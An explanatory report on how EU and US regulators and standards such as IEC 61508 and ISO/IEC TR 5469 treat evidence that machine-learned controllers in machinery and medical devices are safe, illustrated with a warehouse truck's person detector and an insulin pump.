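# What machinery and medical device regulators accept as evidence that learned controllers are safe

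## What is a learned controller, and who decides whether it is safe enough to sell?

A controller is the part of a machine that turns sensor measurements into commands for parts such as a motor, a brake or a pump. In a learned controller, training on data determines some or all of that computation. Engineers choose the form of the calculation, collect examples, and run an optimisation that adjusts the numerical parameters, often millions of them, until the outputs fit the examples well enough. Regulators of machinery and medical devices have long asked makers to show that control software does what its specification requires. They now have to decide what evidence would show this when the rule came from training and nobody wrote it down.

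The controller computes *u = f(y, θ)*, where *y* represents the measurements, *u* the command and *θ* the parameters. In conventional software, an engineer chooses the parameters and can usually give a reason for each value, but in a learned controller, training sets them. If *θ* stays constant during use, the controller is a frozen model, and test results from before the sale still apply afterwards, at least where conditions of use resemble those of the test. An adaptive controller keeps changing *θ* during use, so two units that left the factory identical may behave differently a month later, and the maker will not have tested either in its current form.

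A frozen model has fixed parameters, but it can still fail on a kind of input that was missing from its training data. If the maker replaces it with a newer frozen model, the controller is still not adaptive, because a person has decided on the change and can test the new version first.

This report uses two simplified examples throughout. The first is a driverless warehouse truck. Its camera feeds a neural network, trained on labelled images, whose output indicates whether a person is in the truck's path. A positive output triggers the brake. The second is an insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and an algorithm trained partly on earlier patients' records computes how much insulin the pump delivers. Both controllers are frozen unless the text states otherwise. An important safety difference is that the truck is usually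 safe once it stops, whereas a patient can go without insulin only for a limited time, and an overdose cannot be removed once it is in the body.

### Control functions and safety functions

Most of the rules depend on whether a function does the machine's work or protects people from the machine. Article 3 of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure meant to eliminate or reduce a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. Detecting a person and braking is a safety function of the truck, while driving, steering and lifting pallets are control functions.

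The same article defines a safety component as, among other things, one that the machine does not need in order to work, which gives a rough test. A truck without its person detector can still carry pallets, though more dangerously, but a pump without its dosing algorithm can't treat the patient automatically. The learned part of the pump is therefore the control function itself, and it harms a patient when it does its ordinary job badly. The protective functions around it (a cap on the dose per hour, a cut-off when glucose runs low, and an alarm) can be ordinary code that an engineer can read line by line.

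This changes what a maker has to prove. The truck's maker has to show that a neural network is dependable enough to protect workers from a moving machine. The pump's maker has to show that the algorithm doses well in patients or that the surrounding limits keep its mistakes survivable, and in practice probably both. A truck maker may also choose the pump's arrangement, letting a network steer while a conventional laser scanner handles the braking. The network then has no protective function, and much of what the maker has to prove concerns the scanner instead.

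The Machinery Regulation's definition of a safety component covers only components that are placed on the market independently. A firm that sells person-detection software to truck makers is therefore selling a regulated product, which needs its own declaration of conformity, instructions and CE marking, according to Mondaq's *New Machinery Regulation* (2023). A truck maker that writes the same software in-house sells only a truck, but its assessment of the truck has to cover the software. The software performs a safety function in both cases. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body concerned with occupational risks, lists a vision system that detects humans among its examples of AI devices that affect safety.

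The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has its own definition of a safety component, which legislators rewrote in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus. The definition covers components with a safety function, which now means that their intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. It also covers any component whose failure endangers health and safety, and a steering network that can drive the truck into somebody fits that description fairly well. Recital 7, in the preamble, excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as automation, convenience or performance optimisation. But a recital only helps to interpret an article and cannot override it, so a maker who relied on the label "automation" would be taking a risk. The Omnibus also obliges the European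 Commission, the EU's executive, to write requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, and this definition helps to settle which systems those requirements will cover.

### Who decides in the European Union

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Under both laws, no public authority approves an ordinary machine before sale. Annex III of the Regulation lists the essential health and safety requirements, and Article 8 bars any machine that does not meet them from the market. The maker compiles technical documentation and carries out a conformity assessment, which demonstrates whether the machine meets the requirements. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. The marking is therefore the maker's own statement about its product, and under Article 21 whoever draws up the declaration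 is responsible for its truth.

The essential requirements are general, and EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* explains that the technical detail comes mainly from harmonised standards. The Commission asks the European standards organisations, chiefly CEN and Cenelec, to draft a standard, checks the result against its request, and publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From that date, a machine built to the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must start by assuming that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The presumption applies only to those requirements, and an authority can rebut it with contrary evidence. A maker who doesn't use the standard has to show from first principles that the design meets the legal requirements.

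On 4 September 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* added several dozen references to the list of harmonised machinery standards, including EN 1175:2025, on the electrical and electronic systems of industrial trucks, and the 2025 editions of the two main industrial robot standards. All of them support the old directive, and the decision repeals the whole list from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers therefore need standards with references published under the new Machinery Regulation to claim its presumption of conformity. EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that no harmonised standard on AI was yet available under that Regulation. The AI Omnibus temporarily allows standards harmonised under the AI Act to be used instead, but its preamble cites delays in preparing them.

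If the standards organisations refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver work that does not meet the request, the Commission may write common specifications, provided that no reference to a suitable standard has been published or is expected within a reasonable period. These specifications carry the same presumption. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the Commission proposed in October 2026 to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, and to let makers rely on interim documents until the standard is ready. Four years is still a long time for a technique that changes as quickly as machine learning. Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet adopted the proposal.

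The kind of machine determines who carries out the conformity assessment. For most machines the maker does it alone, through internal production control. Annex I to the Machinery Regulation lists the exceptions in two parts. For a product in Part B, the maker may still assess it alone if it has followed harmonised standards or common specifications that are specific to that category and cover every relevant requirement. Otherwise the maker must use a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has authorised to assess products. For a product in Part A, a notified body is compulsory whatever standards the maker has followed. The notified body may examine a representative specimen (the maker then checks that production matches it), assess the maker's whole quality system, or verify a single unit.

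Two of the six categories in Part A of the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* concern machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour", which the Regulation does not define. One covers safety components with this behaviour, and the other covers machinery with such systems built in to perform safety functions. Under Article 6, the Commission may add a category to Part A if it presents a serious inherent risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards, repeated serious accidents of a similar kind, or uncertainty in existing methods of assessing the risks of a new technology. Learned safety functions closely fit the first and last of these conditions. By the Regulation's logic, then, a lack of settled methods is a reason to bring in an outside assessor but does not in itself prevent sale.

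National authorities may demand the source code or programming logic in the technical documentation, on a reasoned request, where they need it to check compliance. Article 3 of the European Union's Regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that is unambiguous and understandable to humans. That definition suits a conventional controller. In the truck's detector, however, the readable code only describes how to multiply and add. The network's response to a person in a dark jacket depends on its parameters, which no inspector can read the way they read source code. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal computations produce a network's behaviour, is an attempt to make the parameters readable.

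### Who decides in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the pump but not the truck. When a device needs review, the maker submits evidence and the agency itself decides whether the device may be sold. The FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* divides devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices present minimal potential for harm. Class III devices sustain life, are implanted in the body or present a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury. Most of the lowest-risk devices need no review before sale, and the rest have three main routes to market.

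A 510(k) notification is for low- to moderate-risk devices. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate.

A De Novo request is for a device of low to moderate risk that has no predicate. To grant it, the FDA must find that its general rules for all devices, plus special rules for that type where necessary, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

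Premarket approval (PMA), the most demanding route, is for class III devices. The maker must supply valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use.

The standards of proof differ considerably. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes 510(k) review as comparative, while premarket approval requires an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness. A comparison can be no better than the device used as the benchmark, called the predicate, and the FDA has ruled out 1,758 devices as possible predicates since 1976, 84% of them since 2012. The agency also says that 510(k) review is thorough, citing submissions that now average over 1,000 pages, more than twice their length in 2009, and an annual rate below 2% for the two more serious grades of recall. The recall rate is better evidence than the page count, which measures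 effort, but it covers only defects that somebody noticed and traced to the device. It might never reflect a dosing algorithm that performs slightly worse for some patients.

A pump sold in Europe falls outside this system, and in practice outside the machinery rules too, because the EU has a separate law for medical devices, Regulation (EU) 2017/745. Standards work the same way there. Under Article 8, the EU presumes that a device built to the listed harmonised standards meets the requirements they cover.

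### What binds a maker, and what only helps

An EU regulation applies directly as law in every member state, while a directive needs national legislation to carry it out. In the United States, device makers must follow the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and the FDA's regulations under it.

Standards are voluntary in both the EU and the United States, but the maker of a Part B machine in the EU must hire a notified body if it doesn't follow the relevant standards. Rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have led the Commission to propose free public access to standards developed under EU law, which suggests that they are not purely private documents. In the United States, according to the FDA, conformance to a standard is compulsory only when a regulation incorporates it by reference. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, has no legal force by itself. However,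 its safety integrity levels, four grades of protection against dangerous failure, shape the machinery standards, including EN IEC 62061, whose amended version the Commission listed in September 2026.

Guidance has even less authority. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how makers of AI-enabled devices can get later changes authorised in advance. The guidance is final but not binding. A maker may propose another approach, but it then has to persuade the agency that wrote the guidance, and few firms will do so without a strong reason.

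A certificate's legal effect depends on the law behind it. A Part A machine cannot lawfully be sold without a notified body's certificate, and the maker remains responsible for the product even with one. Under Article 20 of the Machinery Regulation, a machine certified under a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the requirements on protection against corruption and on the safety and reliability of control systems, as far as the certificate covers them. A private test house's certificate that a component meets IEC 61508 has neither effect, but the maker can put it in its file as evidence. Such evidence is often persuasive, though an authority can question it. Device makers must register their premises with the FDA and list their products, but the FDA warns that a registration number does not denote clearance or approval.

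## What does IEC 61508 require, and why do learned components fit it badly?

IEC 61508 is a cross-industry standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998 and revised in 2010. In *Functional Safety*, a university course text, Lundteigen (2026) traces the standard to a dispute in the 1980s, when programmable controllers began to replace electromechanical relays. Many safety engineers objected because they found relays easier to understand and verify, and they worried that a software fault could stay hidden for a long time until particular conditions triggered it. Software was also easy to change, but each change could introduce new faults, and the profession had no agreed way of developing it.

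All of these complaints apply to neural networks today. IEC 61508 addressed them for ordinary software by requiring developers to write programs that other people can read, check against a specification and test piece by piece. Training does not produce such a program, which causes most of the trouble with learned components.

### From hazard analysis to validation

The standard organizes its requirements into a lifecycle of sixteen phases, from concept to decommissioning. For the warehouse truck, engineers start by considering the vehicle without any protective system. They list the ways it could hurt somebody, estimate how likely and how serious each would be, and compare the resulting risk with the risk they are prepared to accept. Safety functions, such as person detection and braking, must work together with other measures to reduce the risk to that level. A safety requirements specification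 records what each function must do and how reliably.

Developers then design the hardware and software to that specification. Software development follows a V shape. On the way down, developers turn the safety requirements into an architecture, then a design for each module, then code. On the way up, they test the modules, then the assembled software, then the whole system. Verification checks the output of each stage against the stage before it, while validation checks the finished system against the safety requirements. Independent assessors review whether this work meets the standard. If somebody modifies the system later, the developers return to whichever phase the change affects.

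At the hazard stage, engineers treat the control system as a black box when they decide how reliable it has to be, whatever technology it uses, as Braband and Schäbe (2020) point out in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*. A neural network and a laser scanner that do the same job on the same truck therefore get the same reliability target. Braband works for Siemens, and Schäbe works for the certification company TÜV Rheinland.

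The poor fit starts with the specification. An engineer can require the truck to brake for every person within five metres, but can't write down what makes an array of pixels a person, which is the reason for using a network. As Lundteigen notes, the training data then serve as an implicit specification, and a vaguer one than a safety system normally has. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) lists the phases that a learned safety function would add to the lifecycle, including preparing the data, training, testing the trained model, and monitoring in operation for inputs that drift away from those in training. Existing functional safety standards cover none of these phases, although some of their methods may still be relevant.

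### The four levels and their limits

A safety integrity level (SIL) applies to one safety function, not to the whole machine. Each level sets a range for the rate of dangerous failures, meaning failures that leave the function unable to protect anyone. The range is expressed per demand if the function is needed less than once a year on average, and per hour otherwise.

| SIL | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Corresponding performance level |
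|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b and c |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | none |

Suppose a function must fail on no more than 5 in 1,000 demands, or 1 in 200, which is in the SIL 2 range. If a dangerous situation arises once a year, the function reduces accidents from one a year to an average of no more than one every 200 years. People walk in front of a warehouse truck every day, so the hourly column applies to its person detector.

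According to Lundteigen, the standard uses levels as well as numerical failure rates because a rate gives engineers little guidance on how to write software or organise reviews, and the calculated rates leave out some kinds of failure. The SIL therefore also determines how strict the development methods have to be. "SIL 2" means both a failure rate below one in a million per hour and a set of practices, but following the practices doesn't guarantee that rate.

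Machinery designers can apply the scheme through either ISO 13849-1 or IEC 62061. Both remain in use because ISO 13849-1 was already widespread when IEC 62061, which follows IEC 61508 more closely, came out. Under ISO 13849-1, the designer assesses how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid the harm, then uses a decision tree to find the required performance level (PL), from a to e. IEC 62061 adds the likelihood of the hazardous event and expresses the result as a SIL. It stops at SIL 3 because machines rarely threaten the large-scale disasters for which SIL 4 exists. In both standards, the designer then chooses a hardware structure, such as a single channel, a single channel with test equipment that can shut the machine down, or two channels that can each perform the safety function alone.

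For the truck, severe injury, frequent exposure and some chance of stepping aside lead to PL d, which corresponds to SIL 2. Insulin pump makers do not normally assign a SIL. The pump's software standard is IEC 62304, which Lundteigen places among the sector standards derived from or related to IEC 61508.

### Failures that engineers calculate and failures that they try to prevent

Some failures come from wear and chance, such as a relay contact welding shut or a capacitor aging. Manufacturers have records of how often such parts fail, so engineers can calculate a failure rate for the assembled system and lower it by adding a second channel.

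A systematic failure comes from a mistake. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) reproduces the IEC definition, which describes such a failure as "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause" and removable only by changing something such as the design or the manufacturing process. If a programmer calculates the truck's stopping distance for dry floors only, the truck will overrun on every wet floor. Adding a second channel with the same program won't prevent this, because it will contain the same mistake. There are no tables of failure rates for mistakes like this, so IEC 61508 prescribes development methods to keep them rare, with more and stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels.

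A frozen network's errors are systematic by this definition. The same pixels always produce the same output, and only retraining or another design change will remove the error. But the errors look random from outside because the inputs arrive in no fixed order. Butler and Finelli made this point about all software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, but it receives random inputs from its environment, so it fails at random times.

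Building on this, Braband and Schäbe propose counting a network's errors as random failures and giving them a share of the hourly failure budget that hardware otherwise uses up. At SIL 2, the truck's whole budget is one dangerous failure in a million hours. If somebody steps into its path ten times an hour, and the network gets the entire budget, it may miss one encounter in ten million. A detector that recognises 99.9% of people in single images misses one in a thousand. The two rates aren't quite comparable, because the camera takes many images during each encounter. If misses were independent, three in a row would occur only once in a billion times. But a network that misses a crouching worker in a dark jacket is likely to miss the same worker in the next two images, so the misses are not independent.

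To show how an assessor might find the error rate, Braband and Schäbe work through a deliberately simple classifier. It sorts objects into "left" and "right" by one measured quantity *X*, which follows a normal distribution in each group, with means *m*_L and *m*_R and standard deviations *σ*_L and *σ*_R. Any object with *X* above a threshold *z* counts as "right". The two error probabilities are then

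*α* = 1 − Φ((*z* − *m*_L)/*σ*_L) and *β* = Φ((*z* − *m*_R)/*σ*_R),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the threshold lies five standard deviations from both means, each error has a probability of about three in ten million, which is close to what the truck needs. The figure depends entirely on the far tails of the curve, however, and a sample of a few thousand objects contains almost nothing from there. The authors say themselves that a real application would have to justify the assumed distribution. For camera images of people, nobody has a distribution to assume.

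They also use four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973 to have nearly identical summary statistics. A straight line describes one of them well. Of the other three, one follows a curve, one has an outlier that distorts the line, and one has a single point that determines the line completely. A model can therefore have a good average score and still be wrong. Counting a network's errors as random failures gives a developer a clear target, but the developer still needs evidence that the network meets it.

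### What the prescribed methods would mean for a network's weights

The draft of the software part for the first edition of IEC 61508 (IEC, 1997) prescribes methods in tables, which list techniques for each stage of development and grade each technique at each safety integrity level (SIL). The grades are highly recommended (HR), recommended (R), no recommendation either way (a dash), and not recommended (NR). The 2010 edition keeps the same approach. The major methods differ in how they fit a neural network.

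**Traceable requirements.** The draft has developers verify the architecture against the safety requirements, each module's design against the architecture, and the code against the module's design. In a conventional scanner program, a reviewer can trace the requirement to stop within five metres to a line that compares a distance with a threshold. With a network, the reviewer can trace it only as far as the training script, and can't use it to explain why a particular weight is 0.031 rather than 0.035. A developer can instead trace a requirement to data, for instance by showing that the training set contains enough people in dark jackets. This is useful evidence, but only of what the network had the chance to learn.

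**Reviewable design.** At every SIL the draft highly recommends a modular approach. It also requires developers to consider whether the development and verification teams can read each module. Developers must check source code by static methods, meaning inspection, review or proof without running the program. A network's source code can easily meet these requirements. Its weights are arguably data, and the draft has rules for data too. Developers must protect adjustable parameters against corruption and unauthorised changes, which they can do for weights with a checksum and access control. They must also verify the "correctness of the data values". The draft's example of such data is the program for a numerically controlled machine tool, where an engineer can compare each value with a drawing. A weight has no correct value to compare it with, because many quite different sets of weights would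 give nearly the same outputs.

**Structural test coverage** measures how much of a program the tests have exercised, such as the share of its statements or decision branches that they ran. It belongs to dynamic analysis and testing, which the draft recommends at SIL 1 and highly recommends from SIL 2 upwards. The measure is informative for ordinary software because a branch that no test has entered could contain an undetected fault. But a typical image network applies the same multiplications and additions to every picture, so one photograph of an empty corridor can give 100% statement coverage. A tester could instead record which of the network's internal units switch on. However, 300 units that are each on or off allow about 10⁹⁰ combinations, and although many of those can never occur, no test campaign will reach more than a tiny fraction of the rest.

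**Controlled modification.** When software changes, the draft highly recommends at every safety integrity level (SIL) that developers analyse the impact and verify the changed module again. From SIL 2, they should also verify the other modules that the change affects. Limiting verification to these modules saves work when most of a program is unchanged. But retraining can alter every weight in a network, in which case the whole network counts as the changed module.

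According to the draft, code verification and module testing together provide assurance that a module meets its specification. For a neural network, code verification covers only the arithmetic, so nearly all the remaining assurance has to come from testing. Ladkin argues that software based on older, symbolic AI can mostly be verified by ordinary methods, but that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot handle a trained system whose inner workings resist analysis. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, likewise describes a gap between the methods used in AI and those that conventional standards recommend, and concludes that developers will have to use other safety arguments to address it.

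New tables could fill this gap. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) considers a set of development steps for each kind of AI, with methods graded by SIL, provided that they work as well for AI as the traditional methods do for programmed software at the same level. That condition is reasonable but seems hard to check, because the traditional tables rest largely on professional judgement. The 1997 draft notes that choosing techniques from the tables does not guarantee the required integrity. Defenders of learned components can fairly complain that the standard accepts conventional software at SIL 3 without a direct measurement of one failure in ten million hours, while critics of neural networks often demand that measurement. The best reply is that a competent person who did not write a conventional program can read it and find mistakes,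 which is a real though unquantified reason to trust it.

### The artificial intelligence row

Commentators most often quote row 5 of Table A.2, the software architecture table in IEC 61508-3. The row, "Artificial intelligence - fault correction", has a dash at SIL 1 and NR at SIL 2, 3 and 4. The 1997 draft already had the same wording and grades, and Braband and Schäbe quote them again in 2020.

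Many readers ignore the row's last two words. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reads the row as clearly stating that AI is not recommended at SIL 2 and above, and reports that standards for railways, the process industry and machinery are just as rigid. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, from the chipmaker Analog Devices, gives customers the same reading. Lundteigen goes further, writing that the 2010 edition does not permit AI. *AI at work* (2021), by contrast, describes the row as covering AI functions for error correction.

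The text better supports the narrow reading. Most of the surrounding rows list ways for a system to cope with its own faults, such as error-correcting codes, retrying a failed operation, and falling back to reduced service. Part 7 of the standard, which explains the techniques, has a clause on using artificial intelligence to forecast faults, correct them and support maintenance (C.3.9 in the 2010 edition). The clause presents AI as well suited to these tasks because developers might derive the rules directly from the specification and check them against it. This description fits the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s far better than a network that learned from photographs. Braband and Schäbe reasonably conclude that AI inside the control function is not a reaction to a fault and so falls outside the row.

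This is of limited help to a developer. Annex C of the 2010 edition lists properties that software architecture should have, including correctness with respect to the specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity, predictable behaviour and a design that people can verify and test. Lundteigen and *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* both cite the annex for what AI makes harder to achieve. All of these properties are at least as hard to achieve when a network detects people as when it repairs faults, so if the drafters distrusted AI for fault repair, they would probably not have welcomed it for detecting people.

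That objection is weaker if the controller is frozen. The next row in the table, which has the same grades, covers dynamic reconfiguration, meaning software that rearranges itself while running. Braband and Schäbe explain the objection to both techniques as unpredictability. A system that uses AI to correct its own faults may later behave in ways that nobody tested, and so may an adaptive controller. A frozen model doesn't have this problem, so the reasoning behind the AI row applies to it less strongly, although its design is just as opaque.

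A developer may still use a technique rated "not recommended" (NR), but should set out the rationale in detail during safety planning and agree it with the assessor. Under the draft, the same applies to a developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique. In practice this is a serious hurdle, because the assessor has to sign off on the argument with few precedents to consult, but the decision remains with the developer and the assessor.

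The dispute over the row therefore changes little for the truck's maker. On the broad reading, a SIL 2 person detector needs a written rationale for using AI at all, and another for each highly recommended method, such as static analysis, that the maker can't properly apply to the weights. On the narrow reading, it doesn't need the first rationale but still needs the others. The two commentators also interpret ISO 26262, the road vehicle standard, differently. The edition they discuss does not mention AI. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* infers that the standard allows AI, whereas Analog Devices suggests that carmakers would in theory fall back on IEC 61508. The 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 now addresses learned components directly, as does work on the next edition of IEC 61508.

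### How much testing would be enough?

If nobody can review the weights, a developer might simply run the truck until its record speaks for itself. The mathematics is short. Suppose dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate *λ* per hour. The probability of seeing none in *T* hours is

P(no failures) = e^(−*λT*).

The developer wants to show that *λ* lies below a limit *p*. If the true rate were *p* or higher, a clean record should be unlikely, say 5% at most. Setting e^(−*pT*) = 0.05 gives

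*T* = −ln(0.05)/*p* ≈ 3/*p*.

Engineers call this 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*. Applying the rule to the upper limit of each level gives these results.

| SIL | Upper limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | In years of continuous running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 |

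If one failure occurs, the requirement at SIL 2 rises from 3 million hours to about 4.7 million. Braband and Schäbe give the same figure as the rule for SIL 4, 300 million hours, but for SIL 1 they give 3 million, which is ten times the rule's figure and matches its figure for SIL 2.

A thousand trucks running day and night would together complete 3 million hours in about four months, and 30 million in under three and a half years. A large operator could manage 3 million hours, but it would be testing an unproven safety function with people nearby and would need some other protection in the meantime.

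Butler and Finelli considered harder targets, such as a one-in-a-billion probability that an aircraft's flight control system fails during a ten-hour mission. They calculated that this requires a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with a single test unit and 114 years with ten thousand. They also examined whether developers could save time by extrapolating from how fast a program improves as they fix it. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood similarly concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can scientifically justify claiming are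 relatively modest.

These results leave room for testing as evidence for some safety-critical software, though people sometimes cite them as if they ruled it out entirely. Butler and Finelli reserve "ultrareliability" for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, where SIL 3 begins, and the truck's SIL 2 target falls in the range they call moderate. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that developers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. For machinery, the number of test hours is a heavy burden at SIL 2 and close to prohibitive at SIL 3, but the assumptions behind the arithmetic are a greater difficulty.

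The test has to resemble real use. Three million hours in bright, tidy aisles are no evidence that a truck is safe in a dim loading bay in winter, and hours in which nobody crosses the truck's path hardly test the detector. Failures also have to be independent. A thousand trucks running the same model weights tend to miss the same things, so if they all work among the same few hundred employees in yellow vests, the test provides far less evidence than its hours suggest. Finally, somebody has to notice the failures. If a worker steps aside in time, the missed detection goes unrecorded unless a second sensor captures it. Butler and Finelli make the related point that checking whether each answer was right often takes longer than producing it.

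In principle, slow systems avoid some of this problem. Butler and Finelli show that test time shrinks when a controller makes few decisions per hour and a computer can check them quickly. An insulin pump that decides every five minutes makes 36 million decisions in 3 million hours. At a tenth of a second each, one computer could simulate them in about six weeks. But the patients would also be simulated, so the result would be only as good as the model of their bodies.

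The last assumption, that the system stays the same, is the one learned components fit worst. The test hours apply to only one set of weights, so when retraining changes *θ*, the count starts again at zero. With ordinary software, a developer can sometimes keep part of the old record by showing that a correction left most modules untouched. A retrained network has no such boundary between changed and unchanged parts, and an improvement on dark jackets may reduce accuracy on crouching figures without anyone noticing. A maker who retrained every month would need more than 4,000 trucks running without pause to finish the SIL 2 test before the next version was due. An adaptive controller keeps changing, so it never accumulates hours as a fixed system. Butler and Finelli's calculation assumes a constant probability of failure, and they note that a system whose probability changes over time would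 need even more testing, because testers would have to estimate it separately for each point in time.

### Operating history and prior belief

IEC 61508 has a route, called "proven in use", for components with a long service record. It matters commercially because plants rely on plenty of older software that was not developed to the standard. IEC (2016) published a separate specification on reusing such software in safety functions. The statistics and conditions are the same as for a test. Future inputs must follow the same distribution as past ones, and the record must cover the functions the new application will use. A controller whose operators rarely used its maintenance mode has almost no history in that mode, however long it ran. Braband and Schäbe want assessors to analyse the model itself because, they observe, companies find it hard in practice to accumulate enough failure-free hours.

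The route may be more open to a person detector than it appears. A maker could install the network on trucks that still rely on a laser scanner for braking, run it without letting it control anything, and compare its output with the scanner's. The scanner would protect workers and reveal many of the network's misses. The record would still become invalid the next time the network was retrained, and it would provide little evidence about people the scanner also missed.

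A Bayesian calculation instead starts from what an assessor believed before the test and updates that belief as the hours accumulate. Littlewood and his colleague Lorenzo Strigini took this approach in 1993. They found that an assessor who starts with no view about the failure rate, and then sees *T* hours without a failure, should give the system only an even chance of surviving another *T* hours. The probability of surviving a further *t* hours is *T*/(*T* + *t*), so a thousand-hour test cannot support a claim about a million hours.

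Littlewood, Strigini and others later used Bayesian methods to study how much a better-informed starting point would help. As a simplified example, suppose the truck's detector fails either at 10⁻⁷ per hour, comfortably within SIL 2, or at 10⁻⁶, right at the limit. After *T* hours without failure, the odds in favour of the lower rate have grown by a factor of e^(0.0000009*T*). An assessor who starts with 50% belief in the lower rate needs about 3.3 million failure-free hours to reach 95%, which is no better than the classical answer, while one who starts at 90% needs about 830,000.

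Strong prior evidence therefore cuts the test to roughly a quarter of its length. That could decide whether a project at SIL 2 is affordable, but SIL 3 would still require more than 8 million hours. The argument also then depends on whether the 90% figure is justified. For conventional software, an assessor can base such a figure on a readable design, a disciplined process and the record of similar products, though even then it is partly a guess. A network's developer can show careful data collection and good scores on images held back from training. But those scores are test results, subject to the same doubts about realism and independence, and an assessor who counts them towards the prior can't count them again as part of the test.

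## How do newer standards admit AI into a safety function?

The methods in IEC 61508 do not fit a trained network, and testing can rarely compensate for that. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which engineers usually cite as TR 5469, was the first international document to set out what a developer might do instead. It starts by acknowledging that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it.

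TR 5469 is a technical report (TR), which provides information but sets no requirements, so a maker cannot comply with it and a certificate of compliance would mean nothing. Ladkin points out, however, that courts and other outside organisations treat IEC documents as a guide to what the profession considers good practice, whether or not they contain requirements. A truck maker who ignored TR 5469 might therefore have to explain why after an accident.

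### Usage levels and technology classes

The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Its central scheme has two scales. One is the usage level, which depends on what the AI does in relation to the safety function. The table below adds an example from the warehouse truck for each level.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Illustration |
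|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, which can use it to make decisions automatically | A network detects a person and triggers the brake |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but with no automatic decisions | A network looks for dirt on the laser scanner and alerts a technician |
| B1 | Development tool for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool writes the braking program |
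| B2 | Development tool for a function that cannot decide automatically | An AI tool writes the program that displays scanner faults |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A network steers, and the scanner has to stop the truck more often if it steers badly |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network on a separate computer reads pallet labels |

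At levels A1 to C, the scheme admits only models that finished learning during development. Only level D allows learning in use, so an adaptive controller may neither perform nor influence a safety function. A later clause is less strict and only advises careful consideration before using such systems at levels A to C. The two passages don't quite agree, and a cautious assessor would probably follow the stricter one.

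The technology class depends on whether developers have methods for checking the AI. Class I covers technology that they can develop and review under existing functional safety standards. Class II covers technology for which those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. Class III covers technology for which developers cannot identify such requirements and methods.

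Each element of a product has its own class. The C++ libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic can be Class I, while the deep learning model that runs on them is more likely to be Class II or III. A trained model can also be Class I if engineers can analyse and verify its parameters after training, because they can then treat it like any other software. An insulin algorithm might qualify if training fits three coefficients of a formula that physiologists already understand, but one with a million weights would not.

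The two scales together determine the recommendation. Existing standards suffice for every class at level D and for Class I at every level. For Class II at levels A1 to C, the developer needs an "appropriate set of requirements". According to the document, no adequate set of properties and methods was known for Class III at those levels when it was published. The Class II entry has the same wording at all five levels, although triggering a brake is a much more serious job than displaying a fault. A footnote explains that the developer works out the set for each level from existing risk reduction concepts and the document's later clauses, so the difference between levels depends largely on what the developer includes.

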